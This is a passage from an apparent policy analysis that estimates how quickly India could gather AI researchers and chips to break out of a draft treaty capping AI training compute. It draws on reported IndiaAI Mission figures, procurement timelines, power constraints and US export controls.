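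The existing fee has probably done more to keep ordinary engineers in India, where they are already plentiful, than to keep the top researchers the country lacks. Business Standard reports that Meta's and Google's H-1B filings roughly halved after the fee took effect. Nvidia's rose by about 18% in a year, to 434 in the first quarter of 2026, and its chief executive said the company would keep hiring despite the cost. A $100,000 fee is prohibitive for a programmer who earns little more than that in a year, but it makes almost no difference to a company offering a researcher millions.

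Student numbers matter more in the long run. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell 46% in a year. The missing students might have joined American AI companies around 2030, so the fall leaves India with more graduates at home now but fewer engineers abroad who could return later. An engineer who stays in Hyderabad because she couldn't get a visa doesn't learn to manage a training run on 50,000 chips.

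Not everyone who gives up on moving to America stays in India. In *How the White House's $100,000 H-1B visa fee is impacting America's ability*, CBS News interviewed two technology workers in Hyderabad who had hoped to move to the United States. One had decided on Canada, and the other was applying to Australia. Indian enrolment at German universities rose by nearly 20%, according to Interface. A trade agreement that India and the EU concluded in January 2026 will also make it easier for Indian technology workers to move to Europe. Others will work for American companies while staying in India. Santosh Mehrotra, an economist quoted by Khaleej Times, expects the proposed fee to push more work into global capability centres.

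Reports of people returning are mostly anecdotes. *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) describes an engineer who went back in May 2026 after 15 years. He had lost one job and found another, but no longer wanted to depend on a visa that gave him 60 days to find work after a layoff. The Business Times' *US losing top tech talent to India* reports that the investor Kunal Bahl received more than 60 start-up proposals from founders in the United States after he offered to support people with visa problems. Bahl called the returns a trickle, though he expected them to become a gush. The industry association NASSCOM has no estimate of how many people have returned.

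BCG's data shows no sign of a mass return in 2025. The United States increased its share of the world's skilled migrants by four percentage points that year, although its share of AI workers didn't grow. But the data ends in December, barely three months after the fee took effect, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

### Recalling people in a crisis

A government that needed experienced researchers quickly would have to bring back many more than 9 to 16 a year. Salary would be the easiest obstacle to remove. Paying 50 people $2 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, less than half the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Some would also give up company shares worth far more than their salaries, which a government would struggle to match.

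Citizenship is a bigger problem, because India doesn't allow dual nationality and emigrants who became Americans gave up their Indian citizenship. The most experienced researchers have usually been abroad the longest, so they are the most likely to have changed nationality. India can appeal to their loyalty, but it can't legally compel them to return, and their children may never have lived in India.

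Researchers at frontier companies have also signed confidentiality agreements. An Indian court might refuse to enforce them during a confrontation with the United States, but anyone who owns a house in California or hopes to return there would still have to worry about American courts. The agreements matter more for code and documents than for general experience, such as knowing how to recover a failing training run.

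The American government could restrict the help itself. In 2022 it began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. A similar rule for AI training in India would cover most long-settled emigrants, though not people on temporary visas. But enforcement that treated Indian researchers as suspects might drive people to India whom India couldn't have recruited itself. Interface cites a finding that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018.

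A recall would also be difficult to hide. If 30 or 40 Indian researchers resigned from a few American companies within a couple of months, their employers would notice, and other governments might learn of the breakout before training began, which would give them more time to respond. India could avoid this by recruiting slowly over several years, or by asking emigrants to advise from abroad. An experienced engineer can explain over the phone why a training run keeps failing, but she can't run the project from another continent.

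An AI agreement might itself cause the largest wave of returns. If the United States stopped its companies from training frontier models, they would need fewer of the people who train them. An H-1B holder who loses a job has 60 days to find another or leave the country. If a fifth of the 550 to 950 Indian-trained researchers are on such visas, a halt would put 110 to 190 people at risk of losing their right to stay at the same time, enough to fill the core of a breakout team at least twice over. The companies could keep many of them on permitted work, and some of the rest would choose Canada or Europe. The American government could also extend their visas. Without an extension, some of the people India would most need for a breakout would return home.

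## How much AI compute India has installed

Indian ministers usually describe the country's supply of AI chips by the number of GPUs that the government's IndiaAI Mission has "onboarded", which was more than 38,000 in December 2025. An onboarded GPU is one that a company has won approval to supply, whether or not it is running yet. The number of chips the government could actually use is smaller, and private companies own most of them.

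### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.14 billion) over five years. Private companies bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the lowest bid, called L1, becomes the benchmark. *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs* (Aryan, 2026) reports that other companies can join later if they accept the average L1 price of nearly ₹115 an hour. The state then pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. It doesn't pay for the chips themselves, so the providers own them, according to *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (The Indian Express, 2026).

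The lowest on-demand bid for an H100 was ₹153 an hour, or about $1.70, according to veda.ng, which compiled official tender prices. The Hans India's *IndiaAI Mission* gives the subsidised price as ₹92, 40% less. The government advertises ₹65, but that is an average that includes much weaker chips.

Start-ups, small businesses, government bodies and researchers with enough citations can apply. According to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), requests under 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) get automatic monthly approval, while a committee reviews larger ones. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 5,000 GPU-hours amount to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Officials would therefore already have a record of any subsidised run large enough to report, unless the user split its request.

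### From onboarded to used

The government has announced chips well before they were running. At the end of May 2025, its press office, PIB, published *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*. Around that time, providers had installed only about 17,300, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, and two of the ten companies chosen in the first round had yet to deploy theirs.

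In January 2026 officials told Aryan that nearly 25,000 of the 38,000 onboarded GPUs were operational, which seems to be the latest operational figure. The larger numbers reported since then don't count operational GPUs. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports more than 45,000 onboarded by June. Press reports of 62,000 add 24,000 new GPUs to the old total of 38,000, whether or not they are running. Even the 25,000 figure may be too high, because in May 2026 the investment bank Avendus Capital described over 22,000 GPUs as allocated but still awaiting deployment, according to Goel in *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs*.

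Even fewer chips are in use. Takshashila Institution put the number at 15,114 in February 2026, shared among just over 300 users. A letter from IndiaAI to the providers, which the Economic Times obtained and veda.ng summarises, gives a lower figure of 7,418 GPUs in use, out of 12,638 assigned and 33,099 committed. By that count, about two-fifths of the assigned chips are idle. Takshashila's 15,114 may be a count of assigned chips rather than chips in use. Financial Express quotes a Rhodium Group analysis that nearly 80% of the Mission's GPUs are unused. The letter's figures put the unused share of committed GPUs at 78%, so the two sources may not be independent.

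Officials no longer dispute that there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", as one of them told Business Standard in October 2026 (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government now plans to encourage providers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates.

Takshashila blames the approval process, which replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026) instead blames weak domestic demand. According to Financial Express, Rhodium's reasons are that India's big IT companies prefer global clouds, few start-ups train their own models, most of the AI products Indians use are foreign, and capital is scarce. Rhodium's explanation is probably more accurate. If paperwork were the main obstacle, more Indian companies would skip the portal and rent the same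 chips at full price, and the providers wouldn't need to look abroad for customers.

Low use is a problem for the Mission, but it would make a breakout easier. If 25,000 chips are running and 15,000 are in use, the government could take the other 10,000 without displacing any users. That spare capacity will shrink if providers find foreign customers. Rhodium expects Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, to be keen to rent it for as long as US export controls allow.

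### What kinds of chips they are

Most of the chips from the first round of bidding are suitable for training large models. Providers offered 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. The other 4,300 or so included AMD's MI300X and MI325. The tender prices listed by veda.ng also cover Nvidia's L4, a small chip that runs finished models and has about an eighth of an H100's peak speed, and the newer B200, which is more than twice as fast as an H100. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) also lists 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

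There is no published breakdown by chip type of the 38,000 chips or of the 25,000 that are running, but prices allow a rough estimate of their combined performance. The average L1 price of ₹115 is 82% of the roughly ₹140 that Business Standard gives for an H100. If price is proportional to performance, the 25,000 operational chips are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. The average may not be weighted by the number of chips of each type, so the true figure could easily be a few thousand higher or lower.

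### What the approved projects could train

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh, or 9.318 million, GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 1,060 chips running non-stop for a year. If every chip were an H100 at 40% utilisation, the total would be

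9.318 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A single project that got all of that could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP thirteen times over. The average project gets about 39,000 hours, or at most 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold but far below the cap.

These hours seem too few for the number of chips in use. Even the 7,418 chips in the letter, running continuously, would use 9.318 million GPU-hours in 52 days. The most likely explanation is that the government counts its largest users separately. Sarvam, one of the start-ups it chose to build Indian foundation models, received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to press reports cited by veda.ng. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects.

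Sarvam's reported bill of ₹246.71 crore supports this reading. If the chips were reserved around the clock, it works out to about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the going rate for an H100. The parliamentary reply reported by ANI also lists 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects, although it doesn't explicitly state that their hours are extra.

So the 9.318 million figure leaves out most of the computing that matters for a breakout. Sarvam's allocation alone could supply up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 4,096 H100s would pass the draft treaty's cap in about a week. According to *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025), an official said in September 2025 that Sarvam and three other start-ups together occupied 8,000 to 9,000 GPUs, and that there was no other large concentration of use.

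### How much of the budget has been released

IndiaAI, the agency that runs the Mission, had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, almost two years into the Mission. That is 3.9% of the five-year budget. The ₹400.94 crore figure comes from the government's written reply to the upper house of parliament on 13 February, as reported by veda.ng.

Hindustan Times' *Parl panel flags delays and underutilisation of funds in AI, chip schemes* (2026) reports that the Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25 and ₹256.86 crore in the first nine months of 2025–26, together 2.7% of its total budget. The ministry told a parliamentary committee that the Mission was still at an early stage. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut the 2025–26 allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27.

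The Mission has spent little because, until the latest bidding round, the state paid only when someone used a chip. Business Standard reports that in that round the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to users as they apply. A 40% subsidy on 9.318 million hours at the average price costs about ₹43 crore. If all 38,000 onboarded GPUs ran around the clock, the subsidy would be about ₹1,500 crore a year, and the ₹4,563 crore that the Mission reserves for computing would last three years. The small sum released is therefore further evidence of low use and doesn't mean that the chips are missing. A government that wanted to break out would also have a large approved budget that it has barely spent.

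### India's share of the world's compute

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* for 2026 counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The table compares the Mission's totals with that number. It treats every chip as an H100, which probably overstates India's share slightly.

| What is counted | Chips | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarded, June 2026 | 45,000 | 0.26% |
| Onboarded, December 2025 | 38,000 | 0.22% |
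| Operational, January 2026 | 25,000 | 0.15% |
| In use, February 2026 | 15,114 | 0.09% |
| Used, according to the letter to providers | 7,418 | 0.04% |

India has about 16% of the AI workers in Interface's data. Dividing that by its 0.22% share of AI compute gives a score of about 70 on the test for states with many engineers and few chips. Even if counting the workers in China missing from the data halved India's share of workers, the score would still be about 36.

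But the test is supposed to include every chip on Indian soil, not just the Mission's. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company that also supplies the Mission, is building a cloud with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ* (2026). Each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the finished cloud would have the computing power of at least 40,000 H100s, more than everything the Mission had running in January. American companies also have data centres in India but don't publish how many AI chips are in them.

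Mint's *The great compute buildout* puts India's data-centre capacity at nearly 1.8 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, or 3% of the world's capacity. If Indian data centres held as many AI chips per megawatt as the world average, India would have about 510,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because the older data centres were mostly designed for storage and ordinary business software. Avendus expects India to add 650,000 to 700,000 GPUs over the next five years, and that is during a construction boom. The Mission's 25,000 operational chips would need roughly 35 megawatts with their servers and cooling, or 2% of the country's capacity.

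India would need about 270,000 H100-equivalents for its score to fall to ten, or about 140,000 if China's workers are included. It probably has fewer than 140,000 today, but could reach that number within a few years if the foreign companies build what they have promised.

### Which chips New Delhi could command

The Indian state owns very little AI hardware. PIB reports that the National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 petaflops across universities and research institutes, probably equivalent to a few hundred H100s at most. The government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI. That would equal about 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit.

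Indian companies such as Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio Platforms own most of the Mission's chips, and a determined government could probably get them within days. The companies have their staff and buildings in India and answer to Indian regulators, and few would defy New Delhi in a national emergency. The government might not need to use force, because renting 25,000 GPUs for a year at the average L1 price would cost about ₹2,500 crore, little more than half of the Mission's computing budget. To outsiders, a breakout that began with renting would look like the government starting to use its own programme.

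India also hosts chips owned by foreign companies. Microsoft opened a large data centre in Hyderabad in August 2026, Google is building a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon is investing $8.3 billion in Maharashtra. According to a Rhodium analysis reported by Financial Express, the big cloud companies lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, while facilities that only Indian organisations use account for less than 13%.

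Police could occupy these buildings in an afternoon, but the companies could lock the servers from abroad before anyone had trained a model on them. Engineers could probably wipe ordinary Nvidia servers and have them running again within weeks. Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips would be far less useful because they depend much more on their makers' software.

A seizure would also immediately reveal the breakout to the United States and jeopardise the data-centre investment that companies committed to India in the past year, which Rhodium Group puts at more than $300 billion. New Delhi might accept those consequences late in a breakout, when it had little left to hide. At the start, it could rely on the Mission's chips and whatever part of Yotta's new cloud is running.

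### Why scattered chips are worth less to one training run

About 15 companies own the Mission's chips, with an average of some 1,700 operational GPUs each. The chips are spread across several cities. Yotta's campuses are in Navi Mumbai and Greater Noida, about 1,200 kilometres apart, and another provider, E2E Networks, is building a cluster in Chennai.

Distance matters because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results. Each group of chips uses its own portion of the data to calculate how the model should change. The groups then combine their changes before any can start the next step. Inside one data centre, very fast cables make the delay from this exchange almost unnoticeable.

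Suppose instead that two cities, each with 2,000 H100s, train one model together, and that the model has 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 200 gigabytes after every step, which takes 16 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. The calculation takes about 4 seconds, assuming 10 million tokens (pieces of text) per step, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

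A line ten times faster would cut the wait to less than two seconds, and engineers can also have the sites exchange results less often, though this makes training somewhat worse. Scattered chips are therefore less useful than concentrated ones, but still quite useful. Mixing Nvidia and AMD chips in the same run adds further difficulty because they need different software and the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Separate sites are much better suited to work that can be split up, such as small experiments or generating training data.

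The largest reported allocation to one Indian developer is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take almost two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. All 25,000 operational chips would take just under four months if they were H100s in one place.

Some Indian experts already want the government to concentrate its chips, for commercial reasons. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, that the subsidised GPUs should go to "a few deserving players". The ministry could give one team the use of every chip just by ordering it, but that team would still have to work across several cities. Trucks could bring the chips to a single site, since 25,000 GPUs fit into about 3,100 servers. The site would need about 35 megawatts of spare power and a new high-speed network, and 15 companies would have to shut down part of their business to supply the chips.

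## How quickly India could obtain more chips

India could probably have tens of thousands of new AI chips running within 7 to 13 months of deciding to buy them, if suppliers are willing to ship and a data centre is ready. Without a finished data centre, it would need between 14 months and more than three years. If the United States blocked the sale, India would get very few chips beyond those that had already arrived.

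### From decision to running cluster

A buyer first has to find the money, place an order and wait in the supplier's queue. The supplier may also need an export licence. Meanwhile, builders can prepare the hall, the cooling and the power supply. Once the chips and the hall are ready, engineers install the racks, connect them to each other and test for faulty parts.

| Step | Likely duration | Can it overlap with other steps? |
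|---|---|---|
| Finding the money | About a month for a government in a hurry, much longer for most companies | Yes, with the search for a site |
| Order and queue | 4 to 10 months | Yes, with building and power |
| Export permission | None at present; perhaps 1 to 6 months if Washington required a licence | Yes, with the queue |
| Delivery | 1 to 2 weeks by air | Yes, with the last building work |
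| Building and power | None in a finished hall; 13 to 18 months with generators on site; about 39 months with a new grid connection | Yes, with the queue |
| Installation, networking and testing | About 2 months | Only with later deliveries |

The durations for money, export permission and delivery are rough guesses, and the others come from the projects described below. Because the chips can be in the queue while the builders work, only the slower of the two counts:

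total time = money + the longer of (queue + delivery) and (building + power) + installation

Getting the money would take a month, waiting in the queue for chips 4 to 10 months, and installing them 2 months, for a total of 7 to 13 months. The estimates for new buildings already include installation, because they run until the first chips are working. Chips arrive in batches, so the first few thousand could be in use months before the last.

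### What recent Indian purchases took

The IndiaAI Mission took eleven months to choose its GPU suppliers and just over four to get the chips installed. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, and 19 companies were still competing to supply the first 10,000 GPUs that December, according to Entrepreneur India's *Government Advances IndiaAI Mission with INR 10,000 Crore GPU Procurement Tender*. The winners received letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and had six months to install their chips. By 16 June they had installed over 17,300, as Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports.

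A government in a hurry could skip most of the eleven months by ordering directly. The four months are a less reliable guide to how long a new purchase would take, because some providers may already have owned the chips they offered.

Yotta, one of the Mission's suppliers, has much larger plans. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, an earlier model (Business Standard, *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*, 2026). Gupta expects deliveries between March and June 2027 and service to begin between May and August. On that schedule, the chips would take six to ten months to arrive and about two more to install. The Vera Rubin chips and their networking would cost around $7.5 billion, and the building another $750 million.

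By early November, there was no public report that Yotta had closed the deal, and its finances give reason for doubt. Its operating revenue in the financial year 2024–25 was ₹890.7 crore, or about $95 million, and the Vera Rubin chips would cost nearly 80 times that. Yotta already has more than $1.4 billion in long-term borrowings, according to Mint's *IIFCL tightens loan terms as Yotta's debt tops $1.4 billion*. IIFCL, a state-owned lender, will pay out the last fifth of a $315 million loan for another Yotta data centre only when Yotta proves that it has customers.

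Yotta says that separate equipment lenders finance its GPUs. If they refused to lend, the government could guarantee the loans, since $7.5 billion is less than 2% of its annual spending.

Yotta's planned site can't power both batches. Gupta said the new GPUs would go into a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* that a Japanese consortium called Noetra is building a 140-megawatt site for 27,500 Rubin chips, or 5.1 kilowatts per chip. AM Intelligence, another Indian company, plans on 3.5 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, Yotta's 50,000 Vera Rubin chips would need 175 to 255 megawatts, and the Delhi site could run only 24,000 to 34,000 of them.

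The GB300s would need at least another 90 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 slightly older chips and just over 200 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Yotta's other new building, in Noida, will add 61 megawatts, but the two sites together would fall well short of the 265 to 345 megawatts that both batches need. Yotta could spread the chips over more sites or install them in stages. Unless it has a lot of power elsewhere, it won't have all 95,000 running by August 2027.

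AM Intelligence, whose founders also own the renewable-energy company Greenko, has bought fewer chips but has made firmer commitments. In August 2026 it placed a binding order for about 9,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, to be delivered to Hyderabad four to seven months later, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin*. The article calls them "systems", but 9,000 chips would fill exactly 125 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so the number almost certainly refers to individual GPUs.

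A second binding order followed in October, when AM Intelligence ordered 20,000 chips for about $4 billion, according to two unnamed people quoted in Mint's *Greenko founders-backed AM Intelligence orders 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in $4 billion deal*. The company plans to have the chips running by the second quarter of 2027, but some will go to Malaysia.

Even the smaller order, of 9,000 Vera Rubin chips, would provide more computing power than everything the IndiaAI Mission had running in January. Each chip has roughly four times the peak speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the order equals about 36,000 H100s. Yotta's two batches would add around 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to push India's ratio of engineers to chips below ten if the rest of the world bought nothing in the meantime.

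The Indian delivery dates look surprisingly early, since Free Press Journal also says Nvidia has order backlogs of several years. The companies may have reserved chips long before they announced the orders, or Nvidia may be favouring new customers in a promising market. Japan expects the first data centre for its Rubin chips to open only in June 2028, almost two years after Noetra announced the purchase. A government that had not reserved chips with Nvidia in advance could easily wait longer than ten months.

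The Indian government is also buying more chips, with an October 2026 tender for 10,000 units in clusters of at least 512. In the first round, 17,300 chips were installed about six months after the bidders were announced, so the new units could be running by the middle of 2027. A cluster of 512 H100s would take 57 days to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The state will buy five years of computing time in this round, so it would already have a contractual right to these chips when a breakout began. But at the average price from earlier rounds, five years on 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹5,000 crore. That is more than the Mission's whole computing budget, so the government will need more money, lower bids or fewer hours.

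### Buildings and power

For large sites, electricity usually takes longer to get than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that time to power, the wait until the site can run its first chips, mattered more than any other cost or delay that governments can influence. A year's delay in the United States costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data centre's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity costs less. A year's delay in getting power could also add a year to the breakout time of a state that wanted a dangerous capability, though such a state wouldn't care about the lost revenue.

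The best data on construction times comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres through company announcements and satellite images. Phillips-Robins and colleagues analysed 20 American projects in its database. Sites that generated their own power took an average of 13 months from the start of the project to first operation, compared with 25 months for sites that waited for a grid connection. The sample probably contains too many fast projects, so the researchers use 18 and 30 months in their model.

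The estimate for a grid-connected site in India is 39 months. It depends mostly on two projects by the company Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai, with timelines of about three and a half years each. The Mumbai site took six years counting from when Colt bought the land. Older and smaller Indian data centres generally took two to three years. With so few examples, the true average could be a year higher or lower. Reaching the full 100 megawatts would take about a year after the first chips were running.

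The fastest builders did not wait for a grid connection. OpenAI's Abilene site had its first 147 megawatts working after 13 months, and the Texas regulator approved its gas turbines in 11 days. The first chips arrived in June 2025, and the site was running about 100,000 by December. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory and brought in mobile gas generators, which it started running before it had formal air permits.

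India's government could copy this approach more easily than most companies. It controls the permits, and it could take over an industrial site that already has a large power supply. A big aluminium smelter uses several hundred megawatts, while 25,000 H100s need about 35. The smelter would also have its own transformers, which would save time because buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average for large ones. Workers would still have to install cooling and wiring for the chips, which might take four to six months, but they could do so while India waited for Nvidia to fill the order.

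Taking over existing data centres would work better for older chips than for new ones. Most Indian data halls are air-cooled and allow perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack. H100 servers fit into such halls if engineers spread them out. Noetra's plans allow about 370 kilowatts for each Rubin rack, including its share of the cooling, so the newest chips need a hall designed for them.

India has only a few data halls suitable for AI chips, but the number is growing. In early November 2026 the data-centre operator STTGDC opened a 22-megawatt building in Noida, where the cloud company Neysa will install up to 9,000 GPUs. Neysa announced the arrangement in October and expects the first phase to enter service from the first quarter of 2027, according to Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC’s Noida opening puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026). That would be only two to five months after the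 building opened. Neysa can move this quickly because it did not have to build the hall itself.

### What the United States allows

All of these purchases depend on American permission, which India currently has. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put India in its second tier, whose members could import advanced chips only under licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it had much effect. As of March 2026, no new licensing requirement had replaced it for India, according to the Carnegie India commentary *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026).

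India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, at the end of its AI summit in February 2026. The declaration offers "trusted partners" access to the full range of American AI technology. Indian newspapers presented it mainly as a semiconductor agreement, but Bhandari points out that the text mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once.

Pax Silica probably changed India's political standing more than its access to chips. The licence rule had ended nine months before India signed, and Indian companies were already buying. The declaration also doesn't oblige the United States to sell anything. Bhandari himself writes that details were still missing, and he urges Washington to assure its partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. But now that India has signed, it would be more awkward for the American government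 to suddenly refuse sales, at least while India gives it no reason to.

The experience of the United Arab Emirates shows the risk of relying on such friendships. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the country because of its links to Chinese technology companies (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). The UAE then reduced its use of Chinese technology and moved its security standards closer to American ones. If Washington would restrict exports to a rich partner over its choice of suppliers, it would very likely do the same to a country it suspected of breakout.

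### Once suppliers stop shipping

On an open market, India's main constraints are money, the wait for chips and electricity. Once other governments suspect a breakout, these matter little, because the American government can order Nvidia to stop shipping within days. India has no other supplier of comparable size. American companies supplied all of the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs, according to Joshi. The Indian IT ministry has acknowledged that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", in a statement quoted by TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

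Chips on order therefore can't contribute to a breakout until they arrive. Suppose that Yotta's order goes through and Nvidia delivers the 50,000 Vera Rubin chips at a steady rate from the beginning of March to the end of June 2027. India would have none of them if an embargo began in February, 25,000 if it began at the start of May, and all 50,000 if it began in July. The 25,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Detecting the breakout two months earlier or later would matter more than any improvement India could make in its procurement.

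An embargo would do less damage to chips that were already running. India would lose access to spare parts and Nvidia's engineers, but a cluster could probably keep going for a year or more, with somewhat fewer working chips each month. Smugglers could bring in some replacements. Eight-chip servers are much easier to smuggle than liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne, so smuggling is more likely to keep an old cluster running than to supply a new one.

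### The Emirati supercomputer

India will also host a supercomputer that the Emirates are paying for. The Emirati technology group G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build it in February 2026, and the two governments formalised the deal in May. Its planned speed is 8 exaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the machine would match about 8,000 H100s, a third of what the IndiaAI Mission had running in January.

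Indian law will apply to the machine and its data must stay in India, but this gives the Indian government only limited control. Joshi cites reports that G42 is planning a network of AI facilities that it would build, own and operate for national governments, with India as the first customer. If the government seized the site, it would need engineers who could run the machine without G42's help. Cerebras chips are unusually large and use their own software, so an Indian team couldn't simply add them to a cluster of Nvidia GPUs. In a breakout, the machine would mainly be useful as a second machine for experiments, and only if its operators didn't lock it first.

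### Why Indian chip plants are not yet an alternative

India's government is spending heavily on a domestic chip industry. By March 2026 it had approved ten semiconductor plants, of which one had started commercial production and three were running pilot lines. It has since approved two more, bringing the total commitment to more than ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $17.5 billion), according to Financial Express.

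The most important of India's chip plants is Tata Electronics' ₹91,526 crore plant in Gujarat, which is to process 50,000 wafers a month. It will make chips using 110-nanometre to 28-nanometre processes. These numbers label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process, which is several generations ahead.

An old process can still produce some AI chips. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip with about a twentieth of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It could run trained models but not train new ones. A plant of Tata's size could make millions of such chips a month if it made nothing else, so volume wouldn't be the obstacle.

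India would still need a chip design suited to training, very fast memory, and a network that could connect about twenty times as many chips. It has none of these at the required scale. The government supports 24 chip-design projects, but the uses TelecomTalk lists for them are ones such as video surveillance, drone detection and energy meters. A separate programme is developing Indian processors and accelerators for supercomputers. Designing an accelerator and putting it into production usually takes several years, even for experienced companies. The plant also relies on foreign machines that suppliers could stop servicing. A breakout that started now couldn't count on Indian-made chips, although one planned for the mid-2030s might.

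### Buying before an agreement starts

A state that expects an agreement has a strong reason to buy chips before it takes effect. The draft treaty would cut off sales to outsiders and put members' chips under monitoring. Chips that a country imported before the cut-off would face neither restriction if the country then stayed outside the treaty.

Governments would probably need at least a year to negotiate an AI treaty, and India's recent chip orders have delivery times of four to ten months. A state could therefore wait until the talks looked serious, order chips and still receive them before anyone signed.

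Stockpiling chips before the agreement starts would make sense for India even if it weren't planning a breakout. If Indian companies expect a shortage, they'll want to buy early for ordinary business reasons, and the government may see a reserve as insurance in case other states cheat. If five or six states each bought 50,000 chips, even as a precaution, the agreement would start with much shorter breakout times than its drafters had assumed.

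Cost limits how many chips a state can obtain this way. At the price Gupta gave, 25,000 Vera Rubin chips would cost $3.75 billion, and they lose value quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace their chips every four years. The credit-rating agency India Ratings has warned that Yotta's debts run for more than ten years on average, well beyond the useful life of its GPUs. An agreement that slowed the development of new chips would make cost less of a limit, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

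Large purchases are also very hard to hide. Yotta's chief executive discussed his order with a newspaper before he placed it. Journalists learned of AM Intelligence's second order before the company announced it, and they found the terms of Yotta's loan in documents filed with an Indian ministry. Nvidia knows who its customers are, so if the American government asked, it could probably find out within weeks how many new chips had gone to India.

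It would be much harder to know what the chips were for. A US customer has already bought the first capacity at AM Intelligence's Hyderabad site, so those 9,000 chips look like, and probably are, part of an ordinary export business. The Indian state could still seize them later, though the customer would notice at once. The IIFCL loan offers a less noticeable way to acquire chips. Its terms require Yotta's main shareholder to buy the GPUs at the Noida site eventually, so that the lender can take them if Yotta defaults. The Indian government owns the lender, so the government could end up owning thousands of Nvidia chips through an ordinary bankruptcy.

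Other governments could reduce the incentive to stockpile by choosing an earlier cut-off. A state would gain much less from a last-minute order if the United States limited large deliveries when negotiations began, or if the treaty required members to account for every chip sold since that date. Nvidia's sales records would make large omissions easy to spot. Small purchases would be harder to trace, because a thousand H100s fit into 125 servers and may have changed hands several times, in which case the original sales record would no longer show where they were.

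## How far engineers can make up for missing chips

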